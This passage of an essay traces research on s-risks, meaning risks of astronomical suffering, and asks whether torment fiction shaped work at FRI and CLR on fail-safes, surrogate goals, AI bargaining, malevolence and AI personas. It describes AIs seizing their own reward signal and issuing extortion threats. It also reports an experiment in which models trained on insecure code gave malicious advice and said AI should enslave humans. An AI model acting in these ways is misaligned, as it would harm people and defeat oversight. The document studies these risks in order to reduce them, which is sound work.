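Each route also requires a chain of events to happen. If a route has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a chance of about 3 per cent. With ten such independent routes, the chance that at least one happens is 27 per cent. If each step has a 30 per cent chance instead, that total falls to 2.4 per cent. Two people who disagree moderately about the steps can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of eleven.

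Fiction could distort this argument by making the number of routes seem larger. Enslaved butlers, tortured prisoners and abused game characters might be three separate routes, or three versions of one route in which people own sentient software and nobody protects it. If that one route has a 1 per cent chance in total, the 1 per cent covers all three versions. Someone who gives each new story its own 1 per cent will raise their estimate of the risk with every story, even when the story adds no new route.

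Althaus and Gloor don't make this mistake, since they cite no fiction in this part of the article. Their one real precedent is the evolution of wild animals, in which a process indifferent to suffering produced a great deal of it. They call this weak support, which seems right for a single case, but it is a kind of evidence that fiction such as *Black Mirror* can't provide.

### Why dystopias are easier to write

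Althaus later drew a conclusion from fiction in the LessWrong discussion of Daniel's talk. He argued that a very good future requires many things to go right together, including an end to pain, boredom, injustice and loneliness, while any one of many failures, such as a sadistic programmer or a totalitarian government, could produce a terrible future. He added that it was no coincidence that even the most untalented writer can come up with a convincing dystopia, while most people find it almost impossible to imagine a true utopia in detail.

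The needs of storytelling alone could explain this. A plot needs trouble, and a dystopia provides it from the start, so writers would have more practice with dystopias even if good and bad futures were equally likely.

Still, Althaus has noticed that readers' values lead them to call a society a dystopia because of one horrible institution and to reject a utopia if it has any serious flaw. If a good society had to meet ten independent conditions and had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet them all only about 11 per cent of the time. But most of the failures would have only one or two things wrong, such as boredom or loneliness, which is far from severe suffering on a cosmic scale.

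People also don't choose futures at random. Most ways of putting together the parts of a watch don't produce a working one, yet most new watches keep time because their makers want them to. Althaus accepts that other things are not equal. He also accepts that a single well-designed AI could meet all the conditions for a good future at once, although he thinks building it would require many things to go right.

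The reader who had brought up *Unsong* described the possibilities as a landscape. Most of it is a flat plain of AIs that simply kill everyone. A tall, thin peak of AIs that fulfil human values is surrounded by an extremely deep pit of designs that almost do. Althaus liked this description, but it weakens his point about writers. If most designs that miss the peak end up on the plain, the difficulty of building a utopia mainly makes extinction more likely. Novelists rarely write about such extinction, for the reason Bostrom gave, so comparing fictional utopias with fictional dystopias leaves out the bad outcome that many people working on AI risk consider most likely.

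### "A million times worse"

The same reader had opened the discussion by arguing that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential risk without being a million times less likely. Christiano agreed that people should focus on s-risks if the figure of a million were right, but he didn't believe it was.

He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than extinction and that the available ways of directly reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. Multiplied together, these guesses mean that an s-risk would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction for direct work on it to do more good than the same amount of work on extinction. If it were a million times as bad, the work would do 1,000 times as much good.

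Christiano thought s-risks much less likely than Daniel did. Daniel's reason for his higher estimate was that they require no technology beyond what people worried about extinction already expect, but two outcomes can require the same technology and differ greatly in likelihood. Christiano didn't show how he arrived at his figure of 100 either. He did say that, of the scenarios in the talk, only conflict seemed to him a sensible explanation for optimised suffering.

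His main objection to the million was that the average depends on which of the two outcomes is used as the unit. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an s-risk is two million times as bad as extinction and a 50 per cent chance that the two are equally bad. The average of these ratios is about a million. But if the same person asks how bad extinction is compared with an s-risk, the average is about one-half, which makes the s-risk only twice as bad.

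Christiano referred readers to a post by Tomasik on this problem, apparently *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, an essay about how to weigh the interests of humans, elephants and insects. In it, Tomasik describes Jim, who has a fairly happy life until he dies of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian gives Jim's happiness +10 and his suffering −1, for a total of +9. A more suffering-focused utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one. If the second utilitarian writes this as +10 and −100, the total is −90 and the average of the two views is −40.5. Writing it as +0.1 and −1 expresses the same view, but the total is then −0.9 and the average is +4.05. Whether the average is positive or negative therefore depends on the choice of scale, even though neither utilitarian's view of Jim's life has changed.

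Tomasik concludes that there is no correct scale for averaging different moral views. He prefers to imagine them as factions in a parliament that bargain over resources. His conclusion undermines any claim that s-risks are a million times worse if that figure comes from averaging moral views. It is also a problem for Christiano, who wanted to compare the expected badness of each outcome, which needs a common scale too. It doesn't affect someone who is confident in a single moral view that makes s-risks a million times worse.

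Averaging does work if the uncertainty is about facts, and Christiano's other reason is partly factual. He thought there was a good chance, perhaps more than 25 per cent, that future minds could produce good experiences as efficiently as bad ones, as Shulman had argued. Suppose a universe of suffering scores −1,000,000, and a good universe has a 25 per cent chance of scoring +1,000,000 and otherwise scores +1. The good universe's expected score is about 250,000, so the universe of suffering is only four times as bad as the loss of the good one, rather than a million times. With Christiano's disadvantage of 1,000 for direct work on s-risks, work on extinction would then do 250 times as much good.

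Someone who gives no weight to creating happiness won't be persuaded, because on that view extinction doesn't destroy anything that needs replacing. Christiano had an argument for such people too. Most creatures want to go on living despite the risk of extreme pain, and suffering-focused utilitarians tend to explain this away as a product of evolution. He replied that the strong aversion to intense suffering is also a product of evolution, so it is no better a guide to morality. This is a fair challenge to anyone who distrusts only one of the two instincts, but it doesn't show which to trust.

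Christiano also thought that studying s-risks and looking for better ways to reduce them was much more attractive than any direct measure then known. This fits his numbers, because his factor of 10 applied only to existing measures, and research might discover better ones.

### Pascal's wager

Some people were suspicious of arguments that combined large stakes with small probabilities. One LessWrong reader called the argument from the million a recipe for Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's money by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. The reader who had proposed the million replied that one-in-a-million events are not as rare as meeting God in person.

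Daniel had anticipated the comparison. He asks his audience to remember one thing about the probability of s-risks: "This is not Pascal's wager!" As he describes the wager, hell is so bad that people should try to avoid it however unlikely it is that God exists. Daniel objects that Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, and that nothing in it shows its hell to be more probable than a competing one, whose god might punish people for obeying Pascal's. He says that worries about s-risks come from the best scientific theories and from general knowledge of the world.

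This answers the charge that s-risks are arbitrary, but not the separate worry about fanaticism, the philosophers' term for letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes control a decision. Whether that worry applies depends on how probable s-risks are, and Daniel claims only that his kind of reasoning "could in principle" show that their probability is not negligible.

Christiano's guess suggests that the total risk might be large enough to take seriously. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, an s-risk would have a one-in-a-thousand chance, and people insure themselves against less likely events. For one person choosing a career, the numbers are much smaller. If a whole field of research could reduce the risk by a tenth, and one researcher contributed a thousandth of that, the researcher would have a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference. Only the size of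 the stakes could make this look better than ordinary charity. The same is true of much work on extinction, so this objection is not specific to s-risks.

The problem of competing hells also affects decisions about what to do. Anyone trying to prevent an s-risk has to believe the effort is more likely to help than to harm. Tomasik's SignFlip shows how teaching an AI to care about suffering could make the worst outcomes possible. In the LessWrong discussion, Christiano and another reader, Wei Dai, considered whether having more civilisations that hate suffering would reduce suffering, given that those are the civilisations worth threatening. Wei Dai thought an answer given at the time would very probably be wrong. If an action is equally likely to reduce or increase an s-risk by the same amount, the size of the stakes is no reason to take it.

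Daniel can use Greta to explain what he is worried about, but his reply to Pascal also rules out basing his estimate of the risk on her, because a television programme would be as arbitrary a choice as the book he objects to.

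## Whether the stories shaped the research that followed

A story can affect what people choose to study even if it is worthless as evidence. Torment fiction shaped the research on s-risks if the research would have been different without it, for example if someone took up the question of cruel machines because of AM. It distorted the research if it made the research worse by the researchers' own standard, which was to prevent as much suffering as they could. A story can also shape research for the better, as *Black Mirror* would have if FRI's staff had learned from it about a real danger they would otherwise have missed.

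Nobody can observe how research after 2016 would have gone without the stories, but each kind of story makes some research more attractive than the rest. People who had Greta in mind would look for ways to protect uploads, such as legal rights or a limit on how fast an owner may run them. People thinking of Joe's cabin or the hells in *Surface Detail* would campaign for a ban on digital hells. People thinking of AM would ask how an AI could come to hate people or enjoy hurting them. If none of this work appeared, the stories probably had little effect, but if some of it did, the stories are one of several possible causes.

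The dates are limited evidence of whether the stories shaped the research. All these stories were public before 2016, so FRI's staff could have known them before they began writing about s-risks under that name. The record shows only when they cited torment fiction, which was in 2017.

### Making failures less terrible

By then FRI already had a research programme. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues that advanced AI is hard to get entirely right, because the right people have to build it, know how to give it values, have a satisfactory description of those values, and avoid many technical traps. Gloor proposes that some researchers work on "fail-safe" measures instead, so that a failure would be less terrible.

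Gloor suggested that researchers always give experimental systems "dummy goals" during testing. If a test system unexpectedly became superintelligent, what it did with the world would depend on the goal it happened to have. A dummy goal would be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress, but fairly harmless if a superintelligence pursued it.

Gloor also asked which kinds of uncontrolled AI would cause the most suffering. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to run few simulations and worker programs, because energy spent on anything but paperclips means fewer of them. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, achieves this almost at once. It can then spend the rest of a galaxy's resources guarding against remote threats, perhaps by simulating the evolution of aliens who might one day steal the paperclip. If those simulations contain sentient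 minds, the protector does more harm than the maximiser. Gloor added that protectors might be easier to bargain with. He thought safety work on AIs trained by rewards might be especially valuable, because such an AI could seize control of its own reward signal and then behave much like a protector.

AM has little in common with the uncontrolled AI in Gloor's scenarios, which isn't directly trying to make anything that suffers. Gloor worried about "voiceless" minds a year before Daniel used the same word. His paper also covers human cruelty, including religious fundamentalists who use AI to punish sinners and rulers who enjoy seeing others hurt. That part links to a Reddit forum called simstorture, apparently for people who torment characters in the computer game *The Sims*, and to a page on the film website Moviepilot. Despite these links to popular culture, Gloor names no story, and he credits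 Tomasik with the paper's central idea.

### Deflecting threats

Another line of work, on surrogate goals, began in the same year. *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications, credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann named the idea in a blog post the following year.

Suppose an AI cares about preventing suffering. A rival could exploit this by threatening to create a billion suffering minds unless the AI hands over a star system. To guard against this, the AI's designers could add a surrogate goal that matters to no one else, such as preventing the construction of blue glass pyramids. The AI would care slightly more about preventing the pyramids than the suffering, so the rival would gain slightly more leverage by threatening to build them. The AI would concede as much as before, but if bargaining failed and the rival carried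 out its threat, it would build pyramids instead of creating suffering minds. If one threat in ten were carried out, the surrogate goal would reduce the expected number of victims per threat from 100 million to none.

Surrogate goals closely resemble the decoy that Yudkowsky considered as a protection against sign errors, an idea the Center on Long-Term Risk says he thought of independently. Because Yudkowsky also used the title of Ellison's story as shorthand for the outcomes he wanted to avoid, this link is about as close as the story comes to a proposal in the later research. But surrogate goals are a defence against extortion, and AM doesn't want anything its captives could give it.

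Greta's case is more similar, but Matt pressures the victim herself rather than someone who cares about her. Oesterheld also made his proposal before Daniel's talk.

### Types of s-risk

In 2018 Baumann sorted s-risks into the three types that most later writers have used: incidental (by-products), agential (deliberate) and natural (without any agent). An example of the natural type would be a distant planet where enormous numbers of animals suffered, although nobody had put them there or knew they existed.

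The types matter because they call for different remedies. Natural suffering, for example, would continue until somebody intervened, so keeping dangerous people away from advanced technology would do nothing about it.

Someone who based a typology on torment fiction would probably distinguish sadists from avengers and might never think of natural s-risks. Baumann's writing on agential s-risks focused on threats, which can come from an agent that takes no pleasure in suffering.

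In 2019 Baumann moved further from storytelling. He thought describing individual scenarios "tends to be highly speculative", so he looked for risk factors, which are conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe without causing them. Poor government, for instance, doesn't cause an earthquake but can make its effects much worse. Risk factors are useful because they apply to many scenarios whose details nobody knows.

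### Bargaining between AI systems

The work on threats grew into a broader programme in December 2019, when Jesse Clifton published a research agenda on conflict and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Clifton looked for technical and political ways to avoid such conflict, drawing on game theory, machine learning and international relations. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, he had given a talk called "Rational Crisis Bargaining" at a workshop on s-risks the previous month.

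War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that intelligent agents would ever fight. One possible reason is that each side misjudges the other, for example by taking a serious threat for a bluff. Commitments can also cause a fight that nobody wants. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each build a successor that will always demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may build their successors before noticing that the demands add up to 120 per cent.

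DiGiovanni's agenda, published in 2026, is one of CLR's two current agendas. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Surrogate goals are one example. Another is simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as before but agree to simulate a war and accept its result if bargaining fails.

Suppose a resource is worth 100, a war would destroy 40 of it, and the winner would take the rest. If one side has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a real war is worth 36 to that side on average and 24 to its opponent. A simulated war that cost nothing would be worth 60 and 40. Both sides gain, and they never have to agree on what a fair division would be. (Tomasik had listed simulated battles among the possible sources of astronomical suffering, so the simulation would need to do without sentient soldiers.)

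The arrangement could also tempt people to take bigger risks. If failure does less harm, each side may demand more, just as a driver with good insurance may take less care. The other side will then refuse to take part unless it has some assurance against this. DiGiovanni considers two forms of assurance. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands as it would have if its opponent had refused the arrangement. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demands as it would have if it had known about the refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not its opponent refuses, but would have demanded only 50 had it expected a refusal, meets only the first condition. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the stricter condition is necessary.

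He expects advanced AIs to adopt safe Pareto improvements in most cases but worries that somebody will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its own goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. CLR plans to test whether today's AI models recommend commitments that would rule out such options.

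None of the torment stories would lead a reader to expect this research. Joe's copy has already confessed and AM's captives have nothing to trade, so there is nothing to bargain about in either story. DiGiovanni takes his precedents from history, including single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

### What the organisation published

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026 and labels most of them by subject. The table groups the outputs by those labels. Any output with a label for multi-agent systems or safe Pareto improvements counts under conflict and bargaining, even if it has another label, and unlabeled outputs go in the last row.

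| Subject | 2009–2015 | 2016–2019 | 2020–2023 | 2024–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities and strategy | 10 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 32 |
| Conflict and bargaining | 0 | 5 | 16 | 9 | 30 |
| Ethics | 13 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| AI personas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Decision theory | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Forecasting AI | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Other or no label | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| All outputs | 27 | 46 | 37 | 30 | 140 |

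The busiest year was 2017, with 21 outputs, followed by 2026 with 15. Ethics made up a third of the outputs until 2019 and has almost disappeared since. Conflict and bargaining rose from about a tenth of the outputs in 2016–2019 to more than two-fifths in 2020–2023. Half of the outputs since 2024 are about AI personas, the characters that language models take on.

The count gives a blog post the same weight as a journal article, and the labels record a text's subject but not the reason for writing it. Still, the list is a fair test of the predictions, and two of them fail. The titles and summaries contain no proposal for legal protection for uploads or a ban on digital hells. The nearest outputs are about minds much less human than Greta's. One from 2014 is about whether simple AI systems that learn from rewards deserve moral concern, and one from 2017 discusses training a neural network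 to recognise suffering in images.

Research on protecting artificial minds did begin elsewhere, when the Sentience Institute took up the subject around 2021. In arguing for this research, the institute mentioned science fiction about enslaved robots and people locked in simulations, but it also relied on slavery and factory farming, which are much better evidence of how humans treat those in their power.

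The remaining prediction, research on cruel AI, came true with the work on personas.

### Other reasons for the choice of subject

Tomasik's scenarios of 2011 explain much of the early work, including Gloor's fail-safe proposals.

Researchers at FRI wanted to study such remote scenarios for ethical reasons. In a later appeal to AI alignment researchers, Gloor wrote that the early work on s-risks was "motivated in a peculiar way". Most people who want to do good start with a problem and ask how to solve it. Gloor and his colleagues started with a kind of outcome that would be overwhelmingly bad by their values and asked whether anything like it could happen. They didn't choose it because it seemed especially likely or easy to prevent.

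Gloor recognised that this approach invites bias. People who look for reasons why something terrible might happen tend to find them. Researchers are also likely to have overestimated whichever danger ranks worst in a set of rough estimates. Fiction could make both problems worse, since horror writers also search for terrible possibilities and are good at making them convincing. But hardly any of *Black Mirror*'s many viewers went on to study astronomical suffering, and those who did already believed that preventing suffering should come first.

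Criticism may have affected which s-risks researchers studied. In 2017 Christiano told LessWrong readers that conflict was the only convincing scenario in Daniel's talk, and that the best direct measure he could think of was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion. FRI's later research went in that direction. Christiano can't have started it, because Oesterheld had proposed surrogate goals the year before, and Christiano thought this work was less urgent than AI alignment. His comment could have encouraged people who were already interested. Another reader in the same discussion thought conflict unlikely, because a single superintelligence would soon control everything. Clifton's agenda makes sense only if that reader was wrong and several powerful AIs coexist.

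The skills of the staff also made a difference. Daniel Kokotajlo's name is on at least three of the five forecasting outputs from 2020 and 2021, and the list has no forecasting outputs after 2021. Niels Warncke's name is on at least ten of the fifteen outputs about personas. Researchers may have brought their subjects with them, or CLR may have chosen the subjects and then hired people to work on them. Gloor thought the most promising ways of reducing s-risks often required understanding how AI systems work and how companies train them, and that most people in the field had not specialised in this. The work on personas requires that knowledge.

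A change of director seems to have mattered less. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, but the list has six outputs on bargaining for 2026, more than for any earlier year.

There is less reason to attribute these choices to funders. The Center on Long-Term Risk said in its review of 2025 that it hoped to raise $400,000 towards its 2026 budget. An organisation that needs donations has a reason to study what donors care about, but that alone doesn't show that donors chose its research subjects.

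### Malevolent people

If torment fiction influenced the research at all, it was probably in the work on malevolence. In November 2019, Althaus gave a talk about "malevolent, technologically enhanced humans" at the same workshop as Clifton. The following April, Althaus and Baumann argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that cruel and ruthless leaders endanger the long-term future.

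Althaus and Baumann define malevolence by four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for power or gain, narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness, and sadism is pleasure in causing pain. Everyone has these traits to some degree, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few people in whom at least some of them are extreme.

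Their most extreme scenario does resemble the fiction. They imagine Hitler or Stalin in control of an obedient superintelligence, with mind uploading to make him immortal. Nobody would be left to restrain any sadism he had. To prevent this, they suggest developing tests of malevolence that people can't cheat, which could help keep dangerous people out of high office. They also suggest that if parents ever use genetic technology to have highly intelligent children, it might be important to select against sadism and psychopathy, though they urge extreme caution.

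There is a circumstantial case that fiction contributed to this research. In 2017 Sotala and Gloor worried about sadists with advanced technology and illustrated the danger with *Westworld* and other stories. That year Althaus also listed "sadistic programmers" among the causes of a terrible future, in his comment about how easy dystopias are to write. In 2020 he co-wrote the main paper on the subject.

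Althaus and Baumann give a different reason. They expect malevolent leaders to be dangerous because such leaders "seem to have caused great harm in the past". Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Albert Speer recalled that Hitler repeatedly ordered showings of a film of the executions of men who had tried to kill him. Anyone who knows this history can see, without the example of AM, why a sadist with unlimited power would be dangerous. The paper acknowledges that the historical evidence has weaknesses. Ideology and political instability may explain more than personality does, and historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm.

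The place of sadism in the argument also counts against a strong influence from fiction. Someone who started from AM or *Westworld* would probably put sadism first, but the paper lists it as one of four traits. When a reader questioned whether sadism was worse than the other three, one of the authors agreed that this wasn't clear, and thought Hitler and Stalin had been more Machiavellian and narcissistic than sadistic.

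Later work moves further from fictional villains like AM, which tells its captives how much it hates them. *What is malevolence?* warns that malevolent people can be hard to recognise and that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions.

### Malicious AI

The *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the other current agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), extends the concern with malevolence from people to AI systems. It describes research on how these systems come to have traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. CLR previously concentrated on measuring traits that could cause suffering during a conflict. It now also considers AIs that might want to cause suffering for other reasons, and tries to understand where such traits come from.

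These three traits closely match the torment stories. AM is spiteful, the visitors in *Westworld* are sadists, and the officers who leave Joe's copy in the cabin are punitive. But research on malevolent people had already covered sadism, spite and vengefulness, and CLR's stated argument is that powerful people with such traits have caused great suffering, so powerful AIs with similar traits could do worse.

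Experiments gave the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) a more immediate reason to take up the subject. In a study that CLR lists under 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. In a follow-up, some models gave such answers in up to half of cases. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which showed that insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

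Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* explains this with the idea of a persona, a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a model's training text. Training that rewards one trait in the bundle can bring out the rest, so a model that learns to deceive users about code may also become cruel. Another experiment suggests that asking for an unwanted trait during training can keep the model from adopting it in general. Researchers trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, and every example included an instruction to speak Spanish. Without that instruction, the model later answered in English but still used capitals.

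CLR calls this research "a bit of a bet" that the first very powerful AIs will resemble today's. A perfectly rational AI might act only on its goals and beliefs, and so have no persona worth studying.

The research on cruel AI is what one would expect if AM had influenced the field, but it started seven years after Sotala and Gloor's footnote, and surprising behaviour in real systems explains its timing much better. Stories could still affect this research in a way that nobody at FRI discussed in 2017, because language models learn from human writing, including stories about machines that hate people. One reader of CLR's case for the research suggested writing fiction about well-behaved AIs and adding it to the training data.

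### The case for distortion

A change in emphasis could support the view that torment fiction distorted the field. In 2017 Daniel considered evil intent a tiny part of the problem and worried about voiceless minds. CLR now says its main concern is "the deliberate creation of suffering". Between 2013 and 2017 FRI published work on suffering subroutines, very simple minds, and fish and insects. Since 2020 the publication list has had only one item on ethics, about whether moral claims are objective.

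The stories would push in this direction, since they make human victims easier to picture than suffering subroutines. The Sentience Institute expected society at large to have the same bias, caring about humanlike robots while neglecting minds without bodies. If FRI's researchers shared this bias, *Black Mirror* and Ellison's fiction would have reinforced it.

But the timing counts against a strong effect. Daniel was telling Greta's story while also warning about voiceless minds, and Sotala and Gloor cited AM in a paper with a section on suffering subroutines. The emphasis on deliberate harm grew later, through work on bargaining and personas that was based on game theory and experiments. That work doesn't favour human-like victims either, since a surrogate goal would protect a billion simulated insects from an extortionist just as well as it would protect a billion victims like Greta.

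The change may also have been right by the researchers' own standard. If optimised suffering is far denser than accidental suffering, deliberate harm could deserve most of the attention even if it is much less likely. CLR also says that no single path to catastrophe stands out, so it prefers research that would be useful in many futures. To show that the stories distorted the research, a critic would have to show that spending the same years on minds that cannot speak for themselves would have prevented more suffering, and nobody has estimated that.

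Sotala and Gloor's stories may still have had a small effect on the work about malevolence by keeping attention on sadism until Althaus and Baumann found better evidence for the danger. Neglecting voiceless minds could still be a serious mistake, whatever caused the neglect, because those minds can't draw attention to their own suffering.

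## How readers and later introductions took up the stories

When Sotala posted a link to Daniel's talk on LessWrong in 2017, one reader, who argued that an s-risk could be a million times worse than extinction, wished they could upvote it ten times. Althaus was puzzled, because FRI's 2016 article had made a similar case and someone had shared it on the same forum that October. He asked whether the reader had missed the article or whether the article had failed to explain the idea. The reader replied that they had seen similar articles before, "but somehow this was the first one that shook me".

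### What moved readers in 2017

The reader said the talk had corrected a mistake of theirs. They had assumed that s-risks were much less likely than extinction, which they still believed, and had wrongly concluded that nobody needed to worry about them. But part of what shook them was their own idea that pain is easier to create than anything people value. Wei Dai couldn't find that argument in the talk, and the reader said they had thought of it the day before.

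Another reader thought the talk had succeeded because its argument was clear and "s-risk" was a catchy name, especially for people who already knew "x-risk". The term wasn't new, but earlier texts had not put it in the title. The reader found other articles on the subject hard to follow because of terms like "computronium" and "the two-envelopes problem". They also complained that someone could read the summary, introduction and conclusion of an earlier article without learning that its authors might consider s-risks far more important than extinction. Gloor explained that he and Althaus had deliberately kept their article balanced and avoided very strong claims, but he was concerned that it hadn't got the point across.

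Neither reader mentioned Greta, but her story may still have influenced them, since people often can't tell what persuaded them. Unlike the 2016 article, the talk opened with a story, and its title used the name "s-risks" and claimed that they are the worst existential risks. The first reader had also met the idea before, so the talk may only have completed a change already under way. To separate these effects, someone would have to give similar readers versions of the talk with and without the story, the name and the bolder claim. The comments come only from people who chose to respond, and they all responded to the same version.

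The questions at the conference are a little more informative. In the transcript of Daniel's talk, four of the five questions mention uploaded or emulated brains, and none mentions the "voiceless" minds that he thought people might harm without noticing. Greta's story may have led the audience to think of uploads. But Daniel also presented brain emulation as the best-mapped route to artificial sentience, and that argument could have had the same effect without her.

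After hearing one story, several people in the audience wanted other forms of s-risk they could visualise, because they found it hard to see how to work on a problem they couldn't picture concretely. Daniel answered that the most plausible scenarios did involve artificial sentience, partly because software is easy to copy. He added that a few extreme events cause much of the harm from wars and diseases, so it made sense to concentrate on the worst outcomes.

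### The cost of seeming strange

Daniel worried that s-risks might be "just too weird" to attract funding. He took comfort from AI safety, which people had ridiculed ten years earlier. By 2017 Bill Gates was endorsing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses emulations, paperclip maximisers and mindcrime. Daniel concluded that solid arguments can win support for a strange cause. One success doesn't show how often this happens, since people rarely hear about the strange causes that failed.

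Beginning with *Black Mirror* probably made the subject seem stranger to some people, such as the reader who lost interest because the talk generalised from fiction. Daniel's main real-world example also put people off. He described s-risks as "roughly as severe as factory farming, but with an even larger scope". One LessWrong reader quoted only the first half of the sentence and added "/facepalm". Another, who considered factory farming an efficient way to produce food, thought the comparison showed how out of touch FRI was with ordinary people. Tomasik explained that "severe" referred to how bad things are for each individual, not to the total.

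Factory farming is better evidence than Greta's story, but the comparison with farming works only for people who already think that farmed animals suffer terribly. A reader can object to Greta's months of solitary confinement without having any opinion about farmed animals.

### The fear of a torturing AI

Some later readers understood s-risks to mean that an AI would torture everyone now alive until the end of time. This idea is much closer to AM than to the accidents and conflicts that mainly concerned the researchers. One reader named Ellison's story when asking whether language models that say they are in pain might one day want revenge. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who took s-risks very seriously thought the worst of them would probably not affect people alive today, or any other biological beings.

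The thought of endless torture badly distressed some people, and other forum users tried to help. One explained that the body was reacting to a remote possibility as if it were an immediate threat, and suggested slow breathing and a break from whatever set off the anxiety. They added that nobody knows enough about such scenarios to justify giving up anything valuable because of them. Another pointed to negativity bias, the tendency to dwell on bad possibilities more than good ones, which evolved because worriers survived.

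Others argued about the odds. One made an informal guess that a wonderful future had a 50 per cent chance and endless torture a one-in-a-million chance. Even if the worst pain counted a hundred times as much as the greatest pleasure, the expected good would then be 5,000 times the expected harm. These guesses led to more debate, in which the same person raised the estimate of the risk but still thought a good future far more likely.

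On revenge, the same person replied that language models also produce text about having a great time, depending on the prompt. The person thought a superintelligence that reflected on its ethics would have little reason to torment people who had no part in its mistreatment. They also urged talking to other people and offered to talk by phone. Talking to others is good advice for anyone distressed by this subject, and a doctor or a crisis line can also help.

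Saying nothing about frightening scenarios also has a drawback. LessWrong had an earlier scandal over one such risk. In the 2017 discussion, Sotala recalled that people had reacted either by refusing to mention the subject again or by complaining about how others had handled it. He said he had never seen anyone conclude that the wider class of risks deserved separate study.

### The guidelines of 2019

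FRI's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), adopted a written policy on how to discuss s-risks. EAF reported that before 2018, people concerned with s-risks and people concerned with extinction had worked together very little, so its research received less attention than it could have. After asking for feedback, EAF decided to do less public advocacy for its moral views and more research. In 2019 it worked on two guidelines, one for each group, with Nick Beckstead, who was then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder.

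Vollmer, Torges, Gloor and Althaus (2019) wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* for people who wanted to reduce future suffering. They worried most that a reader might conclude that human extinction would be good and try to bring it about. They thought this most likely in someone who held three beliefs together: that the future will contain more bad than good, that people should act on their own calculations even against common-sense morality and everyone else's values, and that they should take such ideas literally. They condemned any such violence and argued that it would probably backfire and increase suffering.

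They therefore recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks rather than about how bad the future might be. They also advised writers to present opposing views fairly, to promote cooperation, and to consider before publishing whether their least sophisticated reader might come away more pessimistic than they are. They noted that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive, judging by the facts alone. Readers who knew the subject only through AM or Greta would be unlikely to guess this.

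Their last recommendation bears directly on torment fiction, though they don't mention fiction. They warned that graphic descriptions of suffering can lead to rash decisions and "contribute to a distorted view of how likely specific bad outcomes are". They advised writers to use such descriptions only where essential to the main point, and to add context and caveats. They applied the same advice to "vivid descriptions of dystopian futures", which would cover "White Christmas" and "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream".

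FRI nevertheless kept Greta in the written version of Daniel's talk. A note in the text records a revision in June 2019, three months after the first draft of the guidelines. The revised passage acknowledges that many people consider a flourishing future more important than preventing the suffering in a mostly happy universe. Vollmer and colleagues wanted this kind of balance, but the note doesn't give a reason for the change. The story arguably met their standard already, since Daniel tells his audience that it won't happen.

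In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked people who wrote about human survival to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering. He also passed on four readings that EAF recommended, including Daniel's talk and Sotala and Gloor's paper, the two founding texts that contained torment fiction. EAF was recommending these texts to other organisations while warning writers about vivid dystopias.

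Money was one of several motives for the policy. EAF hoped the guidelines would make major funders more interested in its work, and mentioned in this context a two-year, $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Each year's share was about half of EAF's planned budget for 2020. The grant supports Daniel's view that a strange cause can find backers, but EAF evidently thought that tone mattered as well as argument.

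The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. A commenter on its plans for 2020 criticised the policy, saying that playing down suffering-focused ethics might attract staff and donors but could be a loss overall for anyone who wanted more people to hold those views. The commenter suggested two organisations, one to study s-risks and another to promote suffering-focused ethics.

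A forum writer later called the fear behind the guidelines greatly exaggerated. The writer argued that a person who wanted to maximise happiness might in theory want to replace humanity with happier beings, yet nobody avoids talking about happiness for that reason. The fear had some basis, though. When an animated introduction to s-risks appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, one reader asked whether extinction might then be desirable. The video contains no torment fiction, so leaving out such stories doesn't prevent the question. Others replied that many things that make extinction more likely also make s-risks more likely, and that working to prevent the worst futures would do far more good.

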